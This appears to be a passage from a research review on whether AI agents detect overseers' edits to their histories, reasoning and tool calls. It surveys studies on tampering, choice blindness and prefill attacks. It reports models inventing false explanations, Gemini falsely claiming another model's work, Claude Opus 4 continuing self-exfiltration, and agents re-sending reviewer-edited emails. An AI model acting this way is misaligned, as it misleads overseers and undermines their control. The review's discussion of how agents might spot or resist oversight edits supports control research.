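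The tested models had not written the original messages, since both collections are older than the models, though six of them had written some of the replacements. The ratings therefore measure whether a model can tell that a message doesn't match its neighbours, not whether it recognises its own writing. Even in the unaltered versions, each model received a history in which it had written none of the assistant messages, and the models almost never mentioned this. An agent in ordinary use has written most of its own history, so a single action from another source might stand out more.

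The age of the conversations may also explain why three GPT models scored below chance. GPT-4.1 Mini had an AUROC of 0.34, so it could tell original messages from replacements to some extent, but it usually found the originals more suspicious, perhaps because the replacements read more like a modern chatbot's messages.

Wang and colleagues report one of the rare cases in which a model flagged an earlier message without being asked. The message, written in the assistant's name, boasted of identity theft and phone cloning. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to continue and wrote that the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say". Opus explicitly disavowed the message, but it may have been rejecting the criminal content.

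### Finding the message but not the sentences

The researchers also gave each model the chosen message with its sentences numbered and asked which ones someone had inserted or changed. They scored the answers with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of listed sentences that were altered with the share of altered sentences that the model listed.

| Model | Rating the message (AUROC) | Finding the sentences (F1) |
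|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The Claude models were the best at detecting replaced messages and the worst at finding the altered sentences. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can rate a message by comparing it with the rest of the conversation, but to find altered sentences it looks for differences within the message. There were no such differences here because the researchers had replaced the whole message.

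Sonnet 4's answer about the formal message shows how this lowers the score. All 13 sentences were foreign, but it listed only the last one, whose friendly tone differed from the others. It had no false positives but missed 12 sentences, so its F1 was 0.14. A model that listed every sentence without reading any would have scored 1. GPT-4o-mini's higher score may therefore mean only that it gave longer lists.

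The results may differ when an overseer changes only part of an action, since the agent could compare the changed part with the rest. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on rewritten stories, models did better than chance at finding the changed part.

### A wrong word in the model's own sentence

Alberto Cetoli's *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (August 2026) tests a much cruder change. A model answers a simple factual question, such as how many days there are in a week. Each time it produces the word "the", the software replaces it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", and the model has to generate the next token from the altered text.

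Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models, pairing each of 100 questions with each of 101 substitutes. Three of those models then judged all the replies by majority vote. Cetoli excluded trials in which the model never used "the", which made up as much as 15% of the trials for some models.

In all 19 models, the average surprise over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an unaltered answer to the same question. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer; a reply could do both. Between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of replies overall said that a word had been substituted, and no model said so in more than 1.3% of its replies.

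Across the 19 models, the rise in surprise after the swap had a weak negative correlation, about −0.2, with how often the model remarked on the odd word. GPT-OSS 20B had the largest rise but remarked on the word in only 13% of replies, and Mistral-Small-24B had the second-largest but did so in only 3%. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it in 46% of replies, although its surprise rose by only 0.18 nats.

The models had little chance to explain what was happening, because the swaps continued while they wrote. One wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Cetoli exempted "the" after a quotation mark so that models could name the missing word, but an explanation would normally contain other uses of "the", which would still be swapped. The 0.1% figure may therefore understate what the models could have worked out. However, the judges were sometimes generous, and gave credit to a reply that described a substitution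 but located it in the user's question.

All 19 models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. The swaps, like Lindsey's planted words, are also much easier to notice than most edits to an agent's actions.

### Being disturbed, repairing, remarking and naming the cause

These results show four different reactions that could all be called "noticing". Suppose that the agent in the cache example finds the overseer's rerun command in its history. The command could make the agent's next predictions less certain without any visible effect. The agent could repair the problem by issuing a new command that clears the cache. It could remark that the rerun command looks wrong. Or it could write that somebody replaced its command, which is the only one of the four reactions that is spontaneous flagging.

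An agent can correct a step it didn't write without knowing that it didn't write it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was even. They then changed its answer in the history to the wrong one and let it answer again. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the history contained its real answer. (The second prompt could also contain advice that supposedly came from another model.) To correct the edited answer, the model only had to see that it was wrong, not that it had been edited.

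In about a quarter of cases, the model kept a wrong answer to a question that it could reliably answer correctly. Kumaran and colleagues found the same tendency in their main experiment, which used unedited answers. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. A model can thus give a step some extra weight just because the step is presented as its own.

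Models also correct course much more often than they comment on the earlier actions. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent was doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and had them take the next step. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misdeed in about 94% of transcripts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%. Far fewer replies acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong, and even an apology for those actions does not identify them as planted. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the wrongdoing most often, in about 48% of transcripts, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

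### Invented explanations

The models in Cetoli's experiment usually gave an innocent explanation for the odd word. When "rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.'" This was false, because the word it had originally produced was "the". Other replies attributed the word to a typo in the user's question or claimed that it was a joke.

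One reason may be that models explain whatever choice the history contains. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers let random sampling determine a model's choice and then placed that choice in the history. The preferences the model later stated matched the choice in about 99% of cases. Its explanations also fit the choice, so they don't show what caused it. If an overseer asks an agent why it ran a command that had been substituted for its own, a fluent answer is weak evidence that the agent had the reason it gives.

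People do this too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models, which could detect an injected concept but often misnamed it, to the people whom the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

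People can even mistake someone else's choice of word for their own. In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) had people name colours aloud while wearing headphones that blocked the sound of their voices. Sometimes the headphones played a recording of the same person saying a different colour. When the timing was ideal, people missed more than two thirds of these swaps, and in many of those cases believed they had said the word they heard. This is the closest human parallel to Cetoli's swaps, but the inserted words were much more plausible. A person who had said "green" might hear "grey", which sounds similar in Swedish and fits the task.

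### Choice blindness

Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of their choice. In the original 2005 study, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps and often gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made.

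In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with a task AI companies use to train their models. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. On four of each person's 20 trials, Wu then presented the other reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, they did not object.

The justifications suggest that some of these people remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of all cases, the reasons matched the reply the person had actually chosen, though the person did not say that the page displayed the wrong one. In 21%, the reasons matched the reply that had been swapped in. Most of the others were too vague to match either. Language models did the initial sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

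Wu then tested 15 language models. Each model picked the better of two replies and explained why. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one and asked for more detail. Nine models almost always caught the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

In a second version, the model's first answer gave the label of its choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false statement then rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models accepted it significantly more often, while six caught it nearly every time in both versions. Wu concludes that some models had relied on comparing the false statement with their written reasons. But the history still contained the correct label, which contradicted the statement DeepSeek-R1 accepted.

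In this experiment, the experimenter made a false claim about a choice but left the history accurate, so the model could reject the claim by reading the history. An edited history would no longer contain the original action. The swapped page in Wu's experiment on people is closer to an edit, but those people had their own memory of the choice, which a model does not have.

Some models may also have accepted the false report to be agreeable. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering. Across 13 models, including some that had reliably corrected the calm false statement, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. An agent's failure to object to a user's account of its actions is therefore poor evidence about what it recognises.

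### Whether silence means that a model noticed nothing

The strongest evidence that a subject can recognize a change without reporting it comes from research on people. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, participants correctly identified more than four fifths of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms.

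Those answers could be based on memories reconstructed later, but the researchers had also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when a swapped photograph appeared, even when the person said nothing. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Others suspected a computer error or thought they had pressed the wrong key.

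Some similar evidence exists for models, though it concerns changes to their internal states, not to text. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into the stored keys and values for the start of a conversation, then asked the model whether it had detected one. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. But its middle layers contained a clear signal of whether a concept had been injected, which its last layers weakened. When the prompt included a document on how a model might detect such injections, the probability rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms.

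*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a possible reason for such denials. In the model studied, some components promote "No" as the default answer when the model is asked about injected concepts, and an injection has to suppress these components before the model reports it. They don't have this role in the base model, so the default probably comes from post-training. A similar default might keep a model from mentioning foreign text, but nobody has shown this. The document that helped the Qwen model also lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%, so a prompt's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on others.

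The rise in surprise in Cetoli's experiment is weaker evidence of hidden recognition, because an unlikely sample from the model itself could cause the same rise.

The models' good ratings when asked don't settle whether they notice unprompted either, because being asked may be what leads them to compare. In the swapped-intentions experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction*, the model apparently compared its answer with its intention only when asked. Sonnet 4 may likewise have passed over the LangChain passage without considering where it came from, and worked it out only in the rating task.

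Another result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave six models transcripts of their own and other models' work, and asked whether they had written every word of the assistant's messages, without mentioning insertion. Models that had already recognised the foreign transcripts should have answered correctly, but most scored close to chance. On coding tasks, Opus 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 53% with this question and 86% with a detailed one like that in the preference experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception on these tasks, scoring 77% with the plain question. The models had to answer the plain question immediately, so a model that had recognised the text might still have answered wrongly.

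The models also had little reason to mention tampering, since Wang and colleagues had told them to continue naturally and a remark about it would have interrupted the task. Questioning an agent afterwards cannot show whether it had already noticed a change, because it could answer correctly by making a comparison only when asked. The evidence would have to come from before the question, as the pupil measurements did for people.

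## When the reasoning and the action do not match

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can stay in the history after an overseer replaces the action. The agent can then compare its written plan with the command in the history. Experiments on altered reasoning suggest that models often correct a step that looks wrong but rarely conclude that somebody else wrote it.

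### A plan that nobody carried out

In the cache example, the overseer replaced only the command, so the plan in the reasoning includes a step that the command leaves out. The agent can find this mismatch just by reading the reasoning and the command together, without knowing its own style or probabilities.

An overseer could also alter the reasoning, for instance by removing the decision to clear the cache. The plan and the command would then agree, so any evidence of the edit would have to come from the reasoning itself. The style might change partway through, or the argument might have a gap. There would be a gap if, for example, the agent suspected that the cache held old results but then decided to rerun the same test without clearing it.

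### Whether the plan is still there

A replaced command conflicts with the agent's plan only while that plan remains in the history. Anthropic requires any reasoning developers return to be unmodified, so they can replace a command but can't rewrite the reasoning behind it.

The check for changed histories in Anthropic's newest models should also leave the plan in place when the overseer replaces a command before it runs. Nothing before the plan has changed, and the agent writes all its later reasoning after seeing the replacement. But if somebody changes an older command after the agent has gone on reasoning, the check may cause the model to lose later reasoning that referred to the original command.

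Codex may lose an old plan when it compacts a long history. The agent might still have an unwritten intention that conflicts with the command, but it would have no text to check. Wu's experiment on false reports suggests that written reasons can matter a lot, since DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice far more often when it had not written out its reasons.

### Asking models whether their reasoning was altered

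In November 2025, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues published an informal study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, in which they altered the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on maths problems. According to *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the models rarely flagged the changes, but were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. A command that departs from the plan affects a decision, so it may be one of the easier changes to notice.

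Napa and colleagues ran a larger test on four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models worked on 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from a broader exam and 30 competition maths problems. The researchers then altered half of the completed reasoning texts by deleting the second half of the text, replacing all of it with another model's reasoning on the same problem, or inserting a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. They put each text back in the model's own turn.

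In early trials without a warning, the models did not comment on the deletions or the replacements. In the main experiment, the prompt therefore told them that someone could have modified their reasoning, or might have left it alone. Accuracy was still only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give, and often not distinguishable from it. On the two larger question sets, most results were no better than chance even when half of the reasoning was missing. The rainforest sentence was generally the easiest change to detect. When the researchers used a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy fell below chance. (They made this comparison in a version where the model finished half-written reasoning before giving its verdict.)

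These results don't rule out a weak ability to detect changes. A model would need an accuracy of about 57% on 200 questions, or about 68% on 30 problems, before the researchers could distinguish it from guessing. The four models are also weaker than the best closed models, which Napa and colleagues could not test because the developers of those models don't let outsiders write in the model's reasoning.

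The researchers also gave each model reasoning by a different model, told it so, and asked whether anyone had altered the text. The models did about as well as they had on their own reasoning. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot oddities, not special knowledge of how they reason. This is plausible, but reasoning that is missing half its text or contains a sentence about the rainforest looks odd whoever wrote it, so the models had little need for such knowledge here.

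Replacing the whole text is a better test of whether a model knows its own reasoning, because the substitute was a complete attempt at the same problem. The models did poorly on this test too. The paper gives two examples of success, both by Qwen. In one, the steps supported option D but the conclusion named option C. In the other, the reasoning listed three of the options under different letters from those in the question. The letters were swapped in a cycle, so the two models may have received the options in different orders. An overseer's edit wouldn't normally create that kind of mismatch.

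### Finding the altered step

In a further test, Napa and colleagues told the models how their reasoning had been changed and asked them to find the change. On the exam questions, the models found the rainforest sentence between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the researchers deleted or paraphrased a single step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

Such a change can be noticeable when it breaks a regular pattern in the rest of the text, as it did in two rare successes. Kimi found one deletion because its reasoning went through the answer options in order and jumped from G to I. It found one paraphrase because the new sentence began "Option D suggests" where the sentences about other options used "This means". The reasoning in the cache example is too short to have such a pattern, but it mentions two operations, which makes a missing one easier to spot.

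Models are much better at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave several models an existing test of finding the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. On multi-step arithmetic, OpenAI's o3 was right 91% of the time and the open model QwQ-32B 90%. These results can't be compared directly with the 2026 results on paraphrase because the tasks are too different. Still, a model can find a wrong step by checking it against the problem, while it has only the author's habits to help it detect a correct paraphrase.

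### What models do after a change

Von Recum and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model continues from altered reasoning. They used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their open models could solve. They cut off each model's own reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, changed it in one of seven ways and had the model continue eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

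Most models recovered from nearly all the changes. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models still got more than 99% of answers right after as many as five wrong steps, separated by the model's own reasoning.

Recovery often made the reasoning longer. The table shows the change in length across the nine models, relative to each model's original reasoning and excluding the inserted text.

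| Change to the reasoning | Median change in length | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct step by another model | +6% | 0% | +404% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | −62% | +331% |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% | +6% | +502% |
| An unrelated encyclopedia paragraph | +158% | +53% | +665% |
| A wrong step | +16% | +9% | +390% |
| A false mathematical fact | +20% | +11% | +392% |
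| The start of unrelated reasoning | +35% | +21% | +441% |

Most of the highest figures come from one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Its reasoning became several times longer after every kind of change, including harmless ones, so its figures are weak evidence about any particular change.

The correct step by another model is closest to what a competent editor would write, and it caused little disturbance as measured by reasoning length, adding at most 14% for eight of the nine models. The researchers also had models continue reasoning that a different model had begun. Ability seems to matter far more here than whether the reasoning was the model's own. QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases when it had started the reasoning itself, and in 98.4% and 97.1% when weaker models had started it. The smallest model did slightly better with QwQ's reasoning than with its own, at 67.1% against 65.3%.

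Models recovered less well in other experiments. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models by inserting errors into reasoning about maths problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, while larger models lost much less. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports that models could identify most unhelpful thoughts when asked, but often continued from the same thoughts when researchers inserted them into the models' reasoning. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones after a short irrelevant thought. Von Recum and colleagues note that some earlier work on misleading openings used none of the model's own reasoning. An agent in the middle of a task would normally have its own earlier reasoning to return to.

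### Doubt, and how a paraphrase removes it

Models often expressed doubt just after a change to their reasoning, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed such doubt. The share rose after six of the seven changes, most of all after irrelevant or wrong text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Doubt may help a model recover, but the evidence that it causes recovery is mixed. When the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems, recovery from the start of unrelated reasoning improved by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the change was. Recovery from a wrong step improved by less than one point, perhaps because the models already recovered from most wrong steps.

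Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model rewrote all the reasoning so far while keeping its content, the share of doubtful sentences in what followed fell to 7.6%, half the usual rate. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter reasoning, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the rewriting removed the hesitations and the models carried on in the same confident style. But some of the harm may come from the amount of text replaced, since the other changes affected only a single step.

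An overseer who edits an agent's reasoning would miss this problem by checking only whether the agent detects the edits. A smooth rewrite could leave the agent less likely to question the altered text and more likely to make mistakes of its own.

### An error or another author

A model can doubt a step in its reasoning without doubting that it wrote that step. One of the models in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was working on a problem about a two-digit number when the researchers inserted the start of a passage of reasoning about bias in machine learning. The model continued with an example about facial recognition, then wrote, "Wait, I think I went a bit off track there." It noticed that the text was irrelevant but treated the digression as its own.

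The same model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" after a correct step by another model, and checked the step with an example. Von Recum and colleagues interpret the "wait" as recognition of unfamiliar content. It could equally be the routine checking that these models do in unaltered reasoning, and the model doesn't attribute the step to anyone else in its reply.

A model can have good reason to treat a strange step as its own mistake. Its reasoning contains real mistakes and digressions, and it has usually had far more practice correcting them than identifying planted text. The correction is also the same in either case, so working out who wrote a wrong step in a maths problem doesn't help the model reach the right answer.

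### When the conclusion contradicts the steps

A replaced command comes at the end of the reasoning, where the model's own conclusion would normally be. *Process or Result?* (2025) found that changing the figures at the end of a piece of reasoning can lead a model to adopt the false result and ignore the correct steps before it. An agent might similarly accept a replaced command and abandon its earlier plan.

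Later work makes this seem less likely for a model that can keep reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues found that late changes did less harm than early ones, and that their models usually recovered from false statements. They used different models and inserted whole steps instead of changing a final figure, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Agents are closer to their setup because they normally reason again after reading a tool result.

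In the cache example, that result is the same test failure as before. The agent reads its plan to clear the cache, then a command that only reruns the test, then the failure. It will probably decide to clear the cache now, and might explain that it forgot to the first time. It would then have resisted the change to its action without detecting it, and its explanation for the missing step would be false.

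If the overseer had rewritten the reasoning as well, the agent might well do the same thing. The test would still fail, and old results in the cache would still be a likely cause, so the agent could reach its original plan again just by thinking about the problem. So an overseer who sees the agent try the deletion again can't conclude that it remembered its first command or knew that anyone had replaced it.

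## Tool-use histories, missing effects and unexpected state

An agent's history consists mostly of tool calls and their results, which leave less room for style than chat answers do. But the agent can also compare the history with the files and services it has been changing. Wang and colleagues tested models on such histories and found that Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own coding work from other models' with a balanced accuracy of 80% when asked one way and 52% when asked another. Some of the apparent recognition came from clues that have little to do with authorship, such as whether the work had succeeded. An agent might also suspect that an action was replaced if its expected effects are missing, but ordinary software can cause that too, and no study seems to have measured whether agents make this inference.

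### Coding tasks, other agent tasks and chats

Wang and colleagues had six models each work through 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects, along with 100 other agent tasks and 100 everyday chats. In the chats and the non-coding tasks, another model acted as the user. Each model then received finished transcripts as its own conversation history and had to say which ones it had written. Other models had written the rest.

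The researchers asked in four ways, three of them much like the plain, reasoning and detailed versions in the preference experiment. The fourth, the direct question, asked the model whether it had generated the messages or someone had inserted them, and let it explain its answer afterwards. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four of the models.

| Transcripts | Model | Direct | Plain | Reasoning first | Detailed |
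|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 77% | 81% | 67% |
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Other agent tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 64% | 73% |
| Other agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 73% | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Chats | Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 52% |
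| Chats | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 54% | 66% | 73% |

No wording worked best for every model. Opus 4.5 did better in the preference experiment when it reasoned first, but on coding transcripts it did far worse that way than when asked directly. (The paper's text says that its score with reasoning was below chance, but the table gives 52.2%.) Opus 4.6 did much better on coding transcripts when it reasoned first. A researcher who used only the direct question would have concluded that the ability had almost disappeared between the two versions, while one who used only the reasoning version would have concluded that it had just emerged. Each model had only 50 coding transcripts of its own, so a score near chance is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which is too little to explain such large differences.

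GPT-5.2 did well on chats and poorly on code, while Opus 4.5 did the opposite. Wang and colleagues think the models rely on whatever clues each kind of transcript contains, such as the format of tool calls, the length of the transcript or the conventions of the software that ran the agent. In the chats, some clues may have been in the user's messages, because the model acting as the user responded to what the assistant had written.

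This test could be easier or harder than detecting an overseer's edit. The foreign transcripts were foreign throughout, which gave the models far more text to judge than one replaced command would. The researchers also excluded other Claude models' transcripts when they scored a Claude model, so the results don't cover edits by a smaller model from the agent's own family, which an overseer might well use. But an agent with one replaced action could compare it with its genuine actions, which these models couldn't do.

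*Measuring Control Intervention Awareness Across Frontier LLMs*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, likewise found that awareness of such interventions varied substantially across models and task domains.

### Claiming successful work

Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if it ended in success. This success bias was clearest in GPT-5.2 and Gemini models. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a bug, fixed it and rerun the test successfully. Gemini claimed the work as its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." It then described the fix in the first person.

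This resembles models' habit of claiming the better of two texts as their own, which affected many self-recognition studies. It could also explain why GPT-5.2 scored below 50% on code. If the other models solved more of the tasks than GPT-5.2 did, and GPT-5.2 tended to claim successful transcripts, it would claim theirs more often than its own.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias. It answered "not me" to nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones, so its answer is very weak evidence about who wrote any particular transcript.

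Success bias means that an agent's answer to an overseer may depend on how well the replacement worked. The agent may claim an editor's command that makes a failing test pass, and disown a command of its own that fails. In the cache example, the test fails again after the replacement, so an agent with this bias would be more inclined to say that the command was not its own. That answer would be correct, but the agent would be basing it on the failed test rather than on recognizing the edit.

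### A hidden tag

Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models. When GPT-5.2 writes a message through one of OpenAI's interfaces, the server gives it an ID, which Inspect saves with the text. When the researchers reloaded a saved transcript and sent it to certain other models, Inspect added the ID to the end of the assistant's message as a tag full of encoded characters. The tag appeared only in the raw request to the model, not in Inspect's transcript viewer.

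In one transcript, where an agent had sent an email on the user's behalf, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered that it had not written the messages. It explained that it would not put "hidden tracking data" in its responses. Its answer depended on how Inspect had stored the message, not on how the other model writes.

The researchers then compared Opus's answers with and without the tags. On chats, the attribution rate they report (presumably the share of transcripts Opus disowned) was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but the difference is only four transcripts out of 47 and could easily be due to chance.

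Oversight software also has to insert its replacement actions into a stored history, and it could unintentionally leave similar marks when it does. An agent might then seem able to recognise edited actions when it can recognise only that program's formatting.

### Histories full of misdeeds

Wang and colleagues had models continue synthetic transcripts in which an agent was already doing something seriously wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 said the earlier messages were not its own in 88% of these transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic, and the process repeated until each one passed. The researchers cut each transcript off late in the misdeed, let Opus take the next step, and then asked it to answer in one word whether the earlier messages were its own or inserted, "similar to a prefill attack".

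The 88% can't be converted into an accuracy, because the test includes no histories that Opus wrote itself. It is hard to get a model to misbehave that badly on its own, so nobody knows how often Opus would disown a misdeed it had really committed. It might reason that it would never sabotage research, so someone else must have done it. In many cases, Opus had also just refused to continue, which could make it less willing to claim the earlier actions.

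Objectionable content alone may not explain such a high rate. In the preference experiment, Opus detected planted reasoning on serious subjects barely better than guessing, even though it usually rejected the planted view. But a few sentences in favour of seeking power are much milder than a long record of stealing data, and the long transcripts also contained more text in Gemini's style. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

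Opus acknowledged the wrongdoing unprompted in only about 48% of the transcripts, so in at least 40% it must have disowned the history when asked, even though it had not mentioned anything wrong in its previous reply.

The missing comparison also affects what the test can show about safety. Wang and colleagues designed the test partly because Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself to an outside server once it believed it had begun one. Newer models avoid continuing misdeeds much more often than older ones. Claude 3 Haiku avoided this in about 58% of transcripts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, and a model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. Wang and colleagues list three possible explanations: newer models may be better behaved, better at recognising planted misdeeds, or better at recognising tests in general.

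### Replacing the command before it runs

The files on an agent's machine can provide evidence that doesn't depend on style. In the cache example, the agent planned to delete the `.cache` folder and rerun the test, and the overseer replaced this with a command that only reruns the test. Suppose the agent was right to suspect that old results in the cache make the test fail.

The software runs the substitute, `python -m pytest test_prices.py -v`. The output lists each test by name because of the `-v` option, and it shows the same failure as before, as expected if nobody has cleared the cache. The agent then lists the project's files and finds the folder with the old files still in it. This also fits the history, which contains no command that deleted anything. The agent deletes the folder and reruns the test, which passes.

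The leftover folder conflicts only with the plan, so if the software has since summarised the history and dropped the plan, nothing left in the history conflicts with the folder. The agent also has to look at the folder to find the discrepancy. If it clears the cache next, it will remove the evidence without examining it.

### Rewriting the history afterwards

Now suppose the agent's original command, `rm -rf .cache && pytest test_prices.py`, runs before anyone reviews it. It deletes the folder, and the test passes. The overseer objects afterwards and replaces the original command in the history with the rerun command.

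If the overseer leaves the result unchanged, the history contains a failing test, a command that changes nothing, and a passing test. The output also lacks the list of test names that `-v` should have produced. If the overseer also replaces the result with a failure message, this part of the history becomes consistent, but the next real test run will pass for no recorded reason. The folder will also be missing, or will contain only new files if the test run has recreated it.

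All of these observations conflict with the recorded command but fit the plan. An agent that still has its reasoning expects the cache to be gone and the test to pass, so it may see nothing to investigate unless it rereads the command. An agent without the reasoning would find the observations puzzling, although it could also conclude that the test fails at random.

An agent can also come across effects of its earlier actions without looking for them. Suppose an agent emails a customer and somebody later rewrites the message in the history. The customer's reply may quote a sentence that the history doesn't contain. If the overseer had edited the email before it went out, the customer would quote the edited version, which would match the history.

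### When the record keeps the original call

Some widely used software runs an edited tool call but leaves the agent's original call in the history. The agent then reads the command it wrote, followed by the result of a different command.

| What happened to the deletion command | Command in the history | What the agent finds | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced it before it ran | Rerun the test | The old cache | The plan |
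| It ran, and someone rewrote the history | Rerun the test | No cache, or a new one | The history |
| Someone replaced it, but the history kept the original | Delete the cache and rerun the test | The old cache | The plan and the history |

The agent wrote all of the text in the last case, so the only evidence of an edit is in the tool result and the state of the files, not in the text's style or predictability.

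Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, written for developers who build agents with the company's software, explains that an application can change Claude's command before it runs. Claude sees the result but "isn't told you changed anything". Anthropic suggests this option for purposes such as cleaning up file paths and adding constraints.

In its sample code, the application replaces `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, with `/tmp/sandbox` in every shell command, as a routine precaution unrelated to any suspicion. It leaves Claude's other tools unchanged. Suppose Claude creates `/tmp/notes.txt` with a shell command and then tries to open it with its separate file-reading tool. The file is at `/tmp/sandbox/notes.txt`, so the tool finds nothing at `/tmp/notes.txt`, the path in Claude's history. To Claude, the command appears to have succeeded but had no effect.

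LangChain also keeps the original call in the record, but by default it adds a note telling the model which call ran instead. The note describes the change as intentional and authorised, and instructs the model not to issue the original call again. An agent that reads the note doesn't need to infer the change from missing effects. If a developer has switched the note off, the agent is in the same position as Claude in the temporary-file example.

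### Agents that repeat an edited call

LangChain presumably tells models not to repeat the original call because some of them do. In *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, a user, lesong36, reported one case. The user asked an agent running on GPT-5 nano to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". Before the email went out, the reviewer changed the subject to "this is a test" and the body to "don't reply". The tool confirmed that it had sent the edited email, but the agent then tried to send another with the original subject and body.

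The earlier version of LangChain in this report put the edited call in the history, so the call and its result agreed, but both still conflicted with the user's request for "Test" and "Hello". According to lesong36, the agent compared the result with that request and concluded that the job was unfinished. It didn't need to recognise the edit or remember what it had first proposed. An overseer can replace an action and the reasoning behind it, but the user's instructions usually stay in the history and can lead the agent to propose the original action again.

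In the same transcript, before any edit, the agent successfully read an email and then asked to read it again. Since it sometimes repeated calls that nobody had edited, its second attempt to send the message isn't clear evidence that it was reacting to the edit.

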